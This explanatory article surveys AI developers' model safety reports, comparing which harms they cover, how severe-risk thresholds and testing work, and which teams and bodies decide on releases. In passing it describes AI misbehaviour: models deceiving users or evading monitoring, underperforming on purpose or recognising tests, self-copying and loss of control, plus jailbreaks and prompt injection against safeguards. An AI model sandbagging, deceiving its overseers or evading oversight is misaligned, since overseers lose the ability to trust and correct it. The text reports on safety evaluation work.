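# Risk coverage and dedicated risk teams in AI developers' model safety reports

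## What a model safety report contains

A model safety report describes the harms an AI model might cause, the tests its developer ran for them and the protections the developer added. Developers usually publish it with the model or some weeks later. OpenAI and Anthropic call their reports system cards, Google calls its own model cards, and another name in use is "preparedness report". No standard sets what the reports must contain, and Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, expect this to confuse people comparing different companies' products.

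A safety report covers one model or a few closely related models. The company's rules for itself are in a separate safety framework, a standing policy that names the severe risks the company tracks and sets a capability threshold for each, the level of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. The report applies the framework to a particular release. For example, in July 2025 OpenAI launched a version of its chatbot that can operate a web browser. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* records OpenAI's decision to treat the launch as "High capability" in biology and chemistry, which triggered the framework's safeguards for that level.

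The usage policy, by contrast, binds customers. It lists what they may not do with the model, such as commit fraud or produce sexual content about minors.

Anthropic also publishes a periodic risk report that covers all of its models at once. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that every release gets a card, while the risk report follows its own schedule, and that the latest report, from August 2026, describes the company's models as of 15 July. Readers of the card also need the August report, because the card only amends that report's full argument about the danger that a model might act against its developer's intentions.

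### From two pages to two hundred

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a one- or two-page record to accompany every released machine-learning model. Its nine headings include intended use, evaluation data, ethical considerations and caveats. They worried mainly that a model would work worse for some people than for others, as commercial face recognition had for darker-skinned women, so they asked developers to break results down by group. Their two sample cards described a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector. The outline has an entry for out-of-scope uses, modelled partly on warning labels on food and toys, but no heading for deliberate misuse.

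OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (March 2023) gave much more space to misuse. Its roughly 60 pages covered twelve areas of risk, including disinformation, weapons, privacy and cybersecurity. More than 50 experts helped with red-teaming, which means trying to make a model or product behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. The Alignment Research Center, a research group, made a preliminary check of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and concluded that it probably could not yet. OpenAI acknowledged that its experts mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and thought its way of finding them probably favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind. Later that year, OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* (2023) assessed the risks of the version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

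By 2026 the longest reports were as long as books. Anthropic's September card runs to at least 210 pages. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of 28 cards from nine developers, lists the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. Publication has also become more continuous. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists addenda and dated updates alongside new cards, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a change log.

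### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that builds the Gemini models, told the magazine Fortune that one was "forthcoming". *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that Google still hadn't published it a week later. Google published a six-page card in mid-April, three weeks after releasing the model. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who called the documentation "meager" and pointed out that it lacked red-teaming results. Bankston suggested that Google might have released the model before it finished testing, or might have finished and been withholding the results until every user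 had access.

The critics based their case on voluntary pledges. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies pledged to publish a report, including safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, for each major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. Google made similar commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Legal duties to publish came later.

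Google called the charge that it had broken its word "inaccurate". It had labelled the release a preview, and in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) it promised a detailed technical report once per model family, after the 2.5 series became generally available. A longer report appeared in late June, but *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) describes an open letter from 60 UK lawmakers in August. Google replied that the UK AI Security Institute and other third parties had tested the model. The lawmakers wanted Google to count a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it. The dispute depends on how "deployed" is defined, and the lawmakers' definition seems more useful, because people who used the preview in its first three weeks had no card to consult about any risks it carried.

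Like Google, OpenAI had gaps in its reporting. It published the card for its Deep Research product weeks after launch and published none for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not a frontier model.

### One report from front to back

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model in two configurations. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, and offers Mythos, with looser safeguards in some dangerous fields, to vetted people and organisations. Their joint card, dated 1 September 2026, has this layout:

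| Section | Pages | Main contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Introduction | 11–13 | Training data, usage policy, who ran the tests |
| 2. RSP evaluations | 14–44 | Severe risks: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, misaligned models. Outside test by METR (2.3.6) |
| 3. Cyber | 45–58 | Severe risk: cyberattack. Outside attempts on the safeguards (3.5.2) |
| 4. Safeguards and harmlessness | 59–76 | Usage-policy harms, with parts on child safety (4.2) and elections (4.4.3); also mental health and bias |
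| 5. Agentic safety | 77–89 | Misuse of models that act on a computer; hostile instructions hidden in what they read. Outside red-teaming (5.2.1) |
| 6. Alignment assessment | 90–138 | Deception, evasion of oversight, honesty |
| 7. Model welfare assessment | 139–165 | The model's apparent preferences and distress |
| 8. Capabilities | 166–205 | Benchmarks in coding, science and office work |
| 9. Appendix | 206 onwards | Interview questions, a blocklist for one benchmark |

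Among the misuse harms, severe risks come first and take up the most space. The chemical and biological tests alone fill sixteen pages, while child safety and elections get about two each. For a severe risk, Anthropic describes a threat, states a threshold, reports what the model was able to do, and then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. Biology and chemistry have two thresholds. Anthropic treats the model as past the lower one, which concerns help with known weapons, but short of the upper one, which concerns new weapons. Usage-policy harms usually have no threshold. For these, Anthropic reports the percentage of harmful requests the model handled acceptably and the percentage of harmless requests it refused.

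Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, and the outside tests are scattered through the card. Section 4 has no subsection for outside testing, so its assessments of child safety and elections rely more on the company's own measurements than the assessment of cyberattack does. Outside testing can also be narrow in scope. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, had ten working days with the model, scores on 212 benchmarks that Anthropic supplied, and an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff. It judged that the model probably could not fully automate AI research projects lasting several weeks, and stated that it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic was complying with any threshold in its own policies.

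Anthropic already announced a successor to the pair on 9 November, in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) went through the new card in order in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and his headings show the same numbering for the main risk sections. Other companies differ in how they arrange their reports as well as in which harms they list. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the model's answers to harmful requests near the front, and its section on the Preparedness Framework starts on page 71.

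### Testing a model and testing a product

A language model takes in text and produces more text. The product that people use adds standing instructions that the company places before each conversation (the system prompt), filters that screen requests and answers, and staff or software that watch accounts for abuse. Sidhpurwala and colleagues repeat a common comparison of the model to an engine and the product to a car. In 2023, OpenAI already used "system" to include use policies, access controls and monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, for a coding model, separates safety training, which changes the model, from measures such as a sandbox, which limits what the product can access.

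Fable 5.1 shows how far a deployed system's capabilities can differ from those of its underlying model. To guard against cyberattacks, a detector reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. Anthropic therefore considers Fable's performance on cyber tasks nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8, although the underlying model is the strongest at cyber tasks that the company has released. Such filters also catch harmless requests, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the announcement of the previous version, acknowledges. It reports that the safeguards came into play in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

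Even the system prompt makes a large difference to the results. Anthropic sent the model single harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Through the API, which software developers use, and without a system prompt, 94.67% of the answers did nothing to further the harm. On claude.ai, the consumer product, the figure was 99.53%. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately throughout in 60% of cases without the system prompt and 94% with it, with wide margins of error (14 and 7 points). Neither set of results describes the whole product, because the company ran these tests without its real-time filters and later monitoring. Account monitoring is particularly hard to test this way because it looks for patterns over time, while each test scores a single answer or conversation.

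Which version of a model to test depends on the question. To learn how much a model knows about, say, virology, developers use a helpful-only model, a test version without refusal training, because refusals, in which a model declines to do what the user asks, can hide what it knows. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for much of its biology testing because refusals had been lowering the scores, and found that even this version occasionally refused. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. To learn whether jailbreaks work against what the public uses, a tester needs the product with its filters on. A high score from a helpful-only model is evidence of ability but little evidence of what an ordinary user could obtain, and a high refusal rate is poor evidence that a model lacks the ability.

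### Three claims about a harm

In its report, a developer can make three claims about any harm, and each needs different evidence. It can say that it tested for the harm, that someone is responsible for the harm, and that its safeguards hold.

A developer that says it tested for a risk should describe the test, including the requests or tasks, the model version, the grading method and the result. Anthropic gives much of this information for harmful requests, including that its strict grading counts some answers as failures even though they discourage the user. It also revises its tests between releases, so older models' scores change from one report to the next and trends are harder to follow.

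Readers need facts about the organisation, not just test scores, to tell whether someone is responsible for a risk. These facts include the name of a team, its remit, and whether it can delay a release. In its section on harmful requests, Anthropic says "internal policy experts" designed the longer conversations and reviewed the transcripts, but it does not name their team. OpenAI (2025), in the card for o3 and o4-mini, named a Safety Advisory Group as the body that reviewed the results under its framework. A name alone doesn't show how many people do the work or what happens when they object.

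To support a claim that its safeguards hold, a developer needs to have people try to break them and to report how hard they tried. Trajectory Labs, one of the firms that Anthropic contracted, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests testing Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. It found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful requests, and got no complete working exploit from Fable alone. Anthropic says only that it has found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, and it does not expect its filters to be perfect. The test is limited to what Trajectory Labs could find in about 74 hours, and it covered only cyberattacks, so it does not show that the safeguards on biology or child safety work.

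## Which harms the reports cover

A harm usually gets into a safety report because the developer either bans it in its usage policy or tracks it as a severe risk under its safety framework. Google (2026), for example, describes content policies that cover child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information, and separate frameworks for "more nascent risks posed by frontier AI models". The set of rules that a harm falls under largely determines how the developer tests for it and how many pages the results fill.

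### From a banned use to a score

A developer tests a rule in its usage policy by giving the model requests that would break the rule and grading the answers. The result is a percentage, such as OpenAI's safe completion rate, which is the share of requests for which the model's answer and actions stay within policy. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI modelled its main test set on real conversations that its existing models had not yet handled well. This keeps the tests close to what users do, but there are no such conversations for harms that nobody has attempted yet.

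Some harms are covered because of who uses a product or what it can do. ChatGPT has teenage users, so OpenAI tests how the model treats people under 18 in six areas: self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, gore, emotional reliance on the chatbot, and age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. In most of these areas the person at risk is the user, so "misuse" describes them poorly. Because Astra can act on a computer as well as talk, OpenAI grades both what it writes and what it does when someone asks for help with a fraud or a violent attack.

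### From a threat model to a threshold

For a severe risk, the developer starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause mass harm, what steps they would have to take, and which of those steps an AI model could make easier. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets out a five-stage process. The company identifies a risk, assesses how serious it would be without safeguards, adds safeguards, assesses the risk that remains, and decides whether to accept it.

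The company uses the threat model to set a threshold it can test. A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the upper threshold if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattack if, given suitable tools and access, it can discover new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach that level.

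Developers choose which risks to track partly by forecasting what models might soon be able to do, so the list changes as their forecasts change. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattack; automated AI research; and harmful manipulation. According to the report, the company chose these areas because early research had led it to think that severe risk was most likely to arise there. At the time, it took only an "exploratory approach" to misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Eleven months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had a chapter on loss of control that starts on page 63 and runs for more than 25 pages.

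The reports cover some harms in more than one way. OpenAI measures what Astra can do in biology, and separately measures whether the model refuses when automated attackers try to extract biological help from it. Anthropic covers political influence in three places. It puts election integrity with the usage-policy harms and influence campaigns run by AI agents under agentic safety, and it compares the campaign results with a threshold for harmful manipulation.

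### Why one harm fills a chapter and another a line

Google DeepMind's Argon report covers CBRN weapons in twelve pages (21 to 32). It describes the threat model, compares the model with two kinds of threshold (Critical and Tracked Capability Levels), reports further evaluations and outside testing, and considers whether the model recognised the tests or underperformed on purpose. A separate chapter covers the safeguards. By contrast, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) lists child sexual abuse material (CSAM), self-harm, CBRN weapons and cyber weapons in one sentence about requests that the company trained the model to refuse. It refers readers to a single section on refusals for all of them.

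Part of the difference comes from what the developer has to prove. A developer can't release a pathogen to find out whether a model helps people make one, so it has to use substitutes, such as exam questions, laboratory planning exercises or comparisons with experts, and then argue from the results to the real danger. Each step in that argument can be wrong, so the report needs to explain each one. A short section can be adequate for sexual content about children, because the model either produces the content when asked or doesn't, and the content is itself the harm or close to it.

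That explanation doesn't cover every harm on the usage-policy side. A company would need a long study with human participants to learn whether a chatbot's false election claims change how people vote, and a refusal rate is a weak substitute. Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested how well Mythos 5.1 could run influence campaigns without refusal training. The score fell in the range associated with the company's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic still called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test appeared saturated, meaning it had become so easy that it couldn't distinguish strong models from each other.

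Long chapters can also omit essential information. In his review of the newer card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the upper biological threshold, but complained that the company had not made clear what higher result would have crossed it. Without that, he argued, the company collects a lot of data and then makes a judgement call.

Some of the longest treatments are published separately from the release reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than 60 pages to one danger, misalignment in high-stakes settings. It bases its argument on eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the threat modelling is sufficient. The card alone therefore understates how much attention Anthropic gives to severe risks.

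### Coverage at four developers

The table compares OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. For xAI, it mainly uses the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which has one part on the model's behaviour (malicious use and loss of control) and another on its capabilities (CBRN weapons, cyberattack and harmful manipulation). An asterisk marks the two entries for child safety and one for self-harm that come from older reports, xAI's Grok 4 Fast card (September 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026). A dash means it is unclear whether the developer covered the harm.

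| Harm | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Anthropic: Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | Google DeepMind: Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | xAI: Grok 4.20, 7 April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Tested, method given | Tested, method given | Tested, method given | Tested, method given |
| Cyberattack | Tested, method given | Tested, method given | Tested, method given | Tested, method given |
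| Loss of control | Tested, method given | Tested, method given | Tested, method given | Tested, method given |
| Manipulation | — | Tested, result inconclusive | Tested, method given | Tested, method given |
| Self-harm | Tested, method given | Tested, method given | — | Named in a list of refused requests* |
| CSAM | — | Tested under child safety | Verdict: met launch thresholds* | Named in a list of refused requests* |
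| Misinformation and elections | — | Tested under election integrity | — | — |
| Bias | — | Tested, method given | — | — |
| Privacy | — | No heading of its own | — | — |

The four developers agree most closely on the severe risks. All test for biological misuse, cyberattack and loss of control, and explain how. Their treatment of CSAM varies much more, from Anthropic's section of about two pages to Google DeepMind's statement that the model passed.

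All these developers except xAI are known to have released newer models since. OpenAI has published a card for GPT-6.2, and Anthropic has published one for Fable and Mythos 5.2. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that model's general release on 10 November, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) followed eight days later. A version of Google DeepMind's list of model cards with entries up to 5 November includes only one Gemini 4 card, for Argon.

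The comparison does not include Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. Meta's 2025 card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Kahn and Nolan reported that AI safety experts had criticised Meta's card too.

### What a gap or a mention can prove

Readers can conclude little when a developer does not mention a test, as the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows. In April 2025, when the model had no card, Nolan and Kahn asked Google whether the British or American government institutes had tested it, and Google did not address the question in its statement. By August, Google was saying that the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. In the months between, the published documents contained no evidence of this testing.

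Other gaps have more ordinary causes. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) for its evaluation approach, acceptable uses and safety policies, so counting only the harms in the newer card would give too low a total. OpenAI explained that it dropped two of its older tests for prompt injection, in which hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file hijack the model, because recent models had saturated them. Without this explanation, the change could have looked like a loss of interest. Anthropic redacts parts of its risk report, so some of its evidence on severe risks is not public.

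Mentions can also make a report's coverage look more complete than it is. OpenAI says that it filters its training data partly to reduce personal information, but this does not show how often the finished model reveals a private address. A company can likewise describe training a model to refuse requests for CSAM without reporting how often the model refuses them.

Even a reported result may be hard to interpret. When Google DeepMind reports that a model met its launch thresholds for child safety, readers learn only that the model was tested and passed. To judge how reassuring that is, they would need to know how many requests the testers used, what they counted as a failure and where the company set the thresholds. A combined score for several harms can also hide a weakness in one of them. If 95 of 100 test requests concern weapons and five concern children, a model that fails all five and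 passes the rest still scores 95%. Readers therefore need separate results before they can treat a category as covered.

### Why the lists differ

Some harms depend on what a model can produce. Claude outputs only text, so Anthropic doesn't need to test whether it generates abusive photographs, but it still has to test for written sexual content about children. Google makes image and video generators, including Nano Banana, Imagen and Veo, and publishes separate cards for them. Those cards are a better starting point than Argon's for checking Google's work on abusive imagery. Image inputs matter too, and OpenAI tests Astra with disallowed requests that combine text and pictures.

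The safeguards a report can describe also depend on whether the developer releases the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Google keeps Gemini's weights private and publishes those of its Gemma models. For Argon it can describe filters that run while the model is answering, monitoring after launch and action against abusive accounts. Someone who downloads an open model can run it without any of these, and can train it further so that it stops refusing. The harms may be the same, but the developer of an open model has to rely much more on what the model has learned and how it behaves. Kevin Bankston, who criticised the late Gemini card, feared that Google's plan to publish one full safety report per model family would leave versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity without separate results, although further training can change a model's behaviour markedly.

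Who can use a model also affects how it is tested. Anthropic tests Mythos, the version for vetted users, to measure underlying ability, and Fable to measure what the general public gets. Google also has a trusted-access scheme for Argon, the Fairwind Program. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards even for Astra's internal use because of its cyber abilities, and the card has a chapter on these safeguards.

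Developers cover similar harms partly because of their legal duties. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for meeting its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU code, published in July 2025, lists four "systemic risks": CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind's Argon report and xAI's Grok 4.20 card cover the same four. The law can't be the only reason, since Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework in May 2024, more than a year before the code. But it may help keep these four risks in the reports, and it may affect who tests for them. Anthropic hires external evaluators as part of its compliance framework and uses their findings when it judges systemic risks. That would help explain why the external tests in its card mostly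 cover severe risks, while the section on usage-policy harms has none.

The remaining differences come from judgements about severity. Google DeepMind and xAI group manipulation with weapons and cyberattacks. Another company could reasonably decide that persuasion does its damage more slowly and handle it through rules for users. Readers can easily miss this difference because both companies' reports may cover manipulation, even though only one company has set a capability threshold for it.

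### Mass-casualty risks and present harms

Developers argue for concentrating on severe risks partly because the possible damage is so large. A model that helped someone cause a pandemic could contribute to more deaths in one incident than years of bad answers on other subjects. The damage would also be irreversible, whereas some other problems can be corrected after launch. OpenAI, for example, monitors its usage-policy categories after release and adjusts the safeguards as it learns. If a model starts handling conversations about eating disorders badly, the company may be able to notice the pattern and correct it, though too late for the people already hurt. A company that waited for evidence of biological attacks in its traffic might find it only after a catastrophe. On this argument, developers should use the limited weeks before a launch to test first for harms that are too severe to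 discover after release.

The critics reply that harms already happening should not have to compete for attention with predicted ones. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made this case in a March 2023 joint statement responding to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They objected to the letter's focus on hypothetical dangers and pointed to the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. Gebru and Mitchell were among the researchers who proposed the model card in 2018.

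The critics' original concern, that models work worse for some groups than for others, now takes up little space in the longest reports. In Anthropic's September card, political bias and discriminatory answers take up about five pages out of at least 210. The card has one paragraph on crowd workers, who rate answers and try to provoke harmful ones. In it, Anthropic says it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and follow its standards for workers' wellbeing, but gives no figures on pay or conditions. The critics are therefore right about the proportions, at least at Anthropic.

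It is harder to establish whether coverage of severe risks is displacing coverage of other harms. Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, counted the pages in an earlier Anthropic card covering an Opus and a Sonnet model. Of its 122 pages, 36 dealt with frontier risks and 10.5 with ordinary safety evaluations. The closest equivalents in the September 2026 card are 45 pages on severe risks, including cyberattack, and 18 on usage-policy harms, mental health and bias. As a share of the whole document, severe risks fell from about 30% to 21%, while the other harms stayed at roughly 9%. The sections don't match perfectly, and page counts are a crude measure of staff time or money. But at this one company, severe risks got more pages than other harms in both cards, and the counts show no sign that the imbalance grew.

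Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more concerned about those risks without making them less concerned about present ones. This weakens the claim that talk of catastrophe crowds everything else out of public debate. The finding applies less to a company's test programme, where an expert who spends a week on virology cannot spend it on child safety.

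The argument from irreversibility is a good reason to test biology first and most deeply, but it hardly justifies publishing so little about other harms. A developer that has already run a child-safety test could state the number of requests, the grading rule and the score in a paragraph, without taking time away from work on pathogens. It would have to withhold examples of imagery and other illegal material, but it could still publish the totals.

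### Coverage in the wider world of model cards

Two research projects have measured coverage across many more models. The *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish a model. Technical topics appeared in more than 90% of the cards, while safety-critical topics often appeared in fewer than half. The cards were also hard to compare because they used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information.

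The *AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) examined a much larger set of nearly 460,000 cards from the same site. It extracted about 3,000 distinct mentions of risk and compared them with risks described by academics and real incidents recorded in a public database. Developers wrote mostly about technical problems such as bias and safety, while academics gave more attention to effects on society. Neither group paid much attention to fraud and manipulation, although both are common in the incident records.

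These samples include many developers besides the companies that build frontier models. Most people who upload to Hugging Face don't run a public chatbot, and many are sharing a small model or an adapted copy of someone else's. A student who publishes a tool for sorting bird calls has little reason to discuss biological weapons. The low figures therefore don't show how well OpenAI or Google covers risks. Both projects also measured what developers wrote about, so a card could count as covering a risk even if it reported no tests of it.

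The finding on fraud is still relevant to the large developers because both routes can miss fraud. It rarely threatens mass casualties, so it is unlikely to get a capability threshold. A usage policy will ban it, but the ban leads to a published result only if the developer tests for fraud and reports the result separately. OpenAI does report that, when Astra can take actions, it handles harmful requests, including fraud, more safely than its predecessor.

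## The teams that developers say are responsible for risk

Developers' release reports describe tests at length but rarely describe the people who ran them, though they occasionally name a team or a review body such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Most public information about risk teams comes instead from safety frameworks, press reports about departures, and a survey that some of the developers filled in themselves.

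### What the companies told a survey

The survey was part of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit graded nine companies. The institute asked each company for the name and mission of any team working mainly on technical safety research, and the approximate number of full-time technical staff, counting each person once. It defined technical safety research broadly enough to include testing for dangerous capabilities. Five companies completed the survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

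| Company | Teams named | Remit | Technical staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Teams under Johannes Heidecke (Safety Systems) and Mia Glaese (Alignment), with eight "subteams and projects", including Preparedness | Names only | No figure |
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards "and more" | Links to web pages | No figure |
| Google DeepMind | Left blank | Left blank | Left blank |
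| Meta | A preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team; an AI security team | Link to a safety report | No figure |
| Z.ai | Safety Center | Immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks | 10+ |

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, is the only one in the table that gave a headcount, and it gave only a minimum ("10+"). The figure is for its Safety Center, which works on protecting the current product, so it doesn't cover research into future risks.

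OpenAI gave a longer answer, listing eight entries without saying which were teams and which were projects. It listed Preparedness separately from "dangerous capability evaluations", but the Preparedness team's job has been to measure such capabilities, so the two entries may cover some of the same people.

Google DeepMind left the question about safety teams blank, though it answered others in the same part of the survey. The blank is weak evidence that it lacks a safety team, because somebody had to do the work behind the long chapter on loss of control in its Argon report. Alibaba didn't respond to the survey, but the institute credited it with safety work by two groups, one attached to its Qwen models and the other to the company's wider security operation.

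The printed answers may also contain errors or be out of date. On the page with the team question, OpenAI's column repeats Google DeepMind's answer to a different question, including its references to Gemini 3.1 Pro, apparently because of an editing error. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and published in July. By 11 July, Heidecke was leaving OpenAI, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*.

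### How developers divide the work

The survey asked about technical research, so it mostly missed the people who deal with CSAM, fraud and election abuse. Technology companies usually call this work trust and safety. OpenAI (2025) assigned it to "platform safety teams" in a February update on its voluntary commitments. These teams write the usage policies, monitor how people use the models, act against those who break the rules, and pass what they learn to the teams working on the models. At Anthropic, the nearest equivalent seems to be the safeguards team. Under the company's compliance framework, either that team or the security team investigates serious incidents.

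Preparedness teams and frontier red teams work on severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. They mainly try to find out what a model can do, preferably before anyone outside the company can use it. Alignment teams study whether the model behaves as its developer intends, for instance whether it deceives users or evades monitoring.

Several of these groups can share responsibility for preventing a single harm. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help growing a dangerous virus. The preparedness team should already have estimated how much help the model could give, and other staff should have trained it to refuse. If the person keeps rewording the request, the platform safety team may notice the pattern and close the account. The harm can still happen even if each team does its own job well, for example if nobody tells the people who train the model which rewordings worked.

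Which team handles a harm depends partly on how the company expects to control it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which set out in May 2026 how the company meets its legal duties, covers influence operations and election interference under "harmful manipulation". OpenAI considers monitoring after release often better for handling these risks than evaluating the model beforehand. Much of the responsibility therefore falls on people who monitor accounts rather than people who test models, and the monitoring work is less likely to appear in a report written for launch day.

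### From a biological threat to a launch decision

OpenAI's handling of biological weapons risk is a useful example because the company has published documents on most of the steps. OpenAI first defines severe harm, which includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Among CBRN threats, it prioritizes tests for biological threats because it considers their potential damage greatest.

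OpenAI then describes levels of ability, which the governance framework calls tiers. A Tier 2 model could meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. The baseline is someone with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year is sensible, because each new model might look like a small step if OpenAI compared it only with the previous one. A Tier 3 model could either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, if connected to suitable equipment, make a regulated or new biological threat with no human involvement.

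The company then runs evaluations with score levels set in advance. A low score on some of them can help rule out that a model has reached a tier, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. Staff therefore also consider red-teaming by human experts, outside consultations and more expensive third-party evaluations. OpenAI calls the final determination "a holistic judgment", and it has sometimes treated a model as having reached a tier because it couldn't rule that out.

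GPT-5, released in August 2025, went through an earlier version of this process. The Future of Life Institute reconstructed the steps from the model's card. OpenAI gathered internal and external test results into a Capabilities Report for the SAG, which concluded that the reasoning version of GPT-5 had reached the High threshold for biology and chemistry. The Preparedness team then compiled the protections into a Safeguards Report, and outside red-teamers tested them. The SAG oversaw both stages with support from OpenAI's leadership and external experts, and the company launched the model.

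Outsiders can examine the tests and the conclusion in a case like this, but they have little way to judge the SAG's deliberation, since a launch could go ahead as planned after either a careful review or a weak one. They would need to know whether any member objected and whether the group had ever asked for a delay.

Some of OpenAI's reviews now take place before launch. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. This rule became relevant to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI said it had placed at that level for cyberattack in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a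 method that rewards a model for good results. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, a model now has to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of company leaders from different departments, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions and can reverse them or order a different course.

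The Future of Life Institute's index recommends removing the leadership's power to override OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG). There is a case for keeping this power, since executives answer for the whole company and an advisory group can be too cautious as well as too lax. But it is hard to hold anyone accountable for an override that nobody outside the company hears about. OpenAI could keep the power and publish each override and the reason for it.

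At Anthropic, one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, oversees the company's safety framework and approves decisions to develop or deploy models based on risk assessments. The chief executive ultimately decides whether a risk assessment is adequate and what should follow from it. After the two approve a risk report, they send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear whether either body could veto the decision.

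As an exception, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report if Anthropic's argument for going ahead rests largely on the claim that its model adds little to the danger competitors already pose. This constrains the executives, but only when they rely on that argument. Anthropic also lets staff report breaches of the policy to an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, which would matter if the complaint were about that officer.

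Google DeepMind is less specific. Its framework requires the "appropriate governance function" to find the remaining risk acceptable before an external release, but doesn't say what that function is. An earlier version named councils that might review the company's plans, including its AGI Safety Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) The institute concluded that it was still unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. In the survey, Google DeepMind described its framework as fully implemented, but outsiders can't easily check this without knowing which body makes the decision.

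At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can request more testing or require further protections, and the Chief AI Officer must approve a model before deployment. The Chief AI Officer also oversees the whole evaluation process, so Meta's structure makes clear who decides but does little to separate assessing a model from approving it. Meta's board has general oversight, but the framework doesn't specify what power the board has over a particular release.

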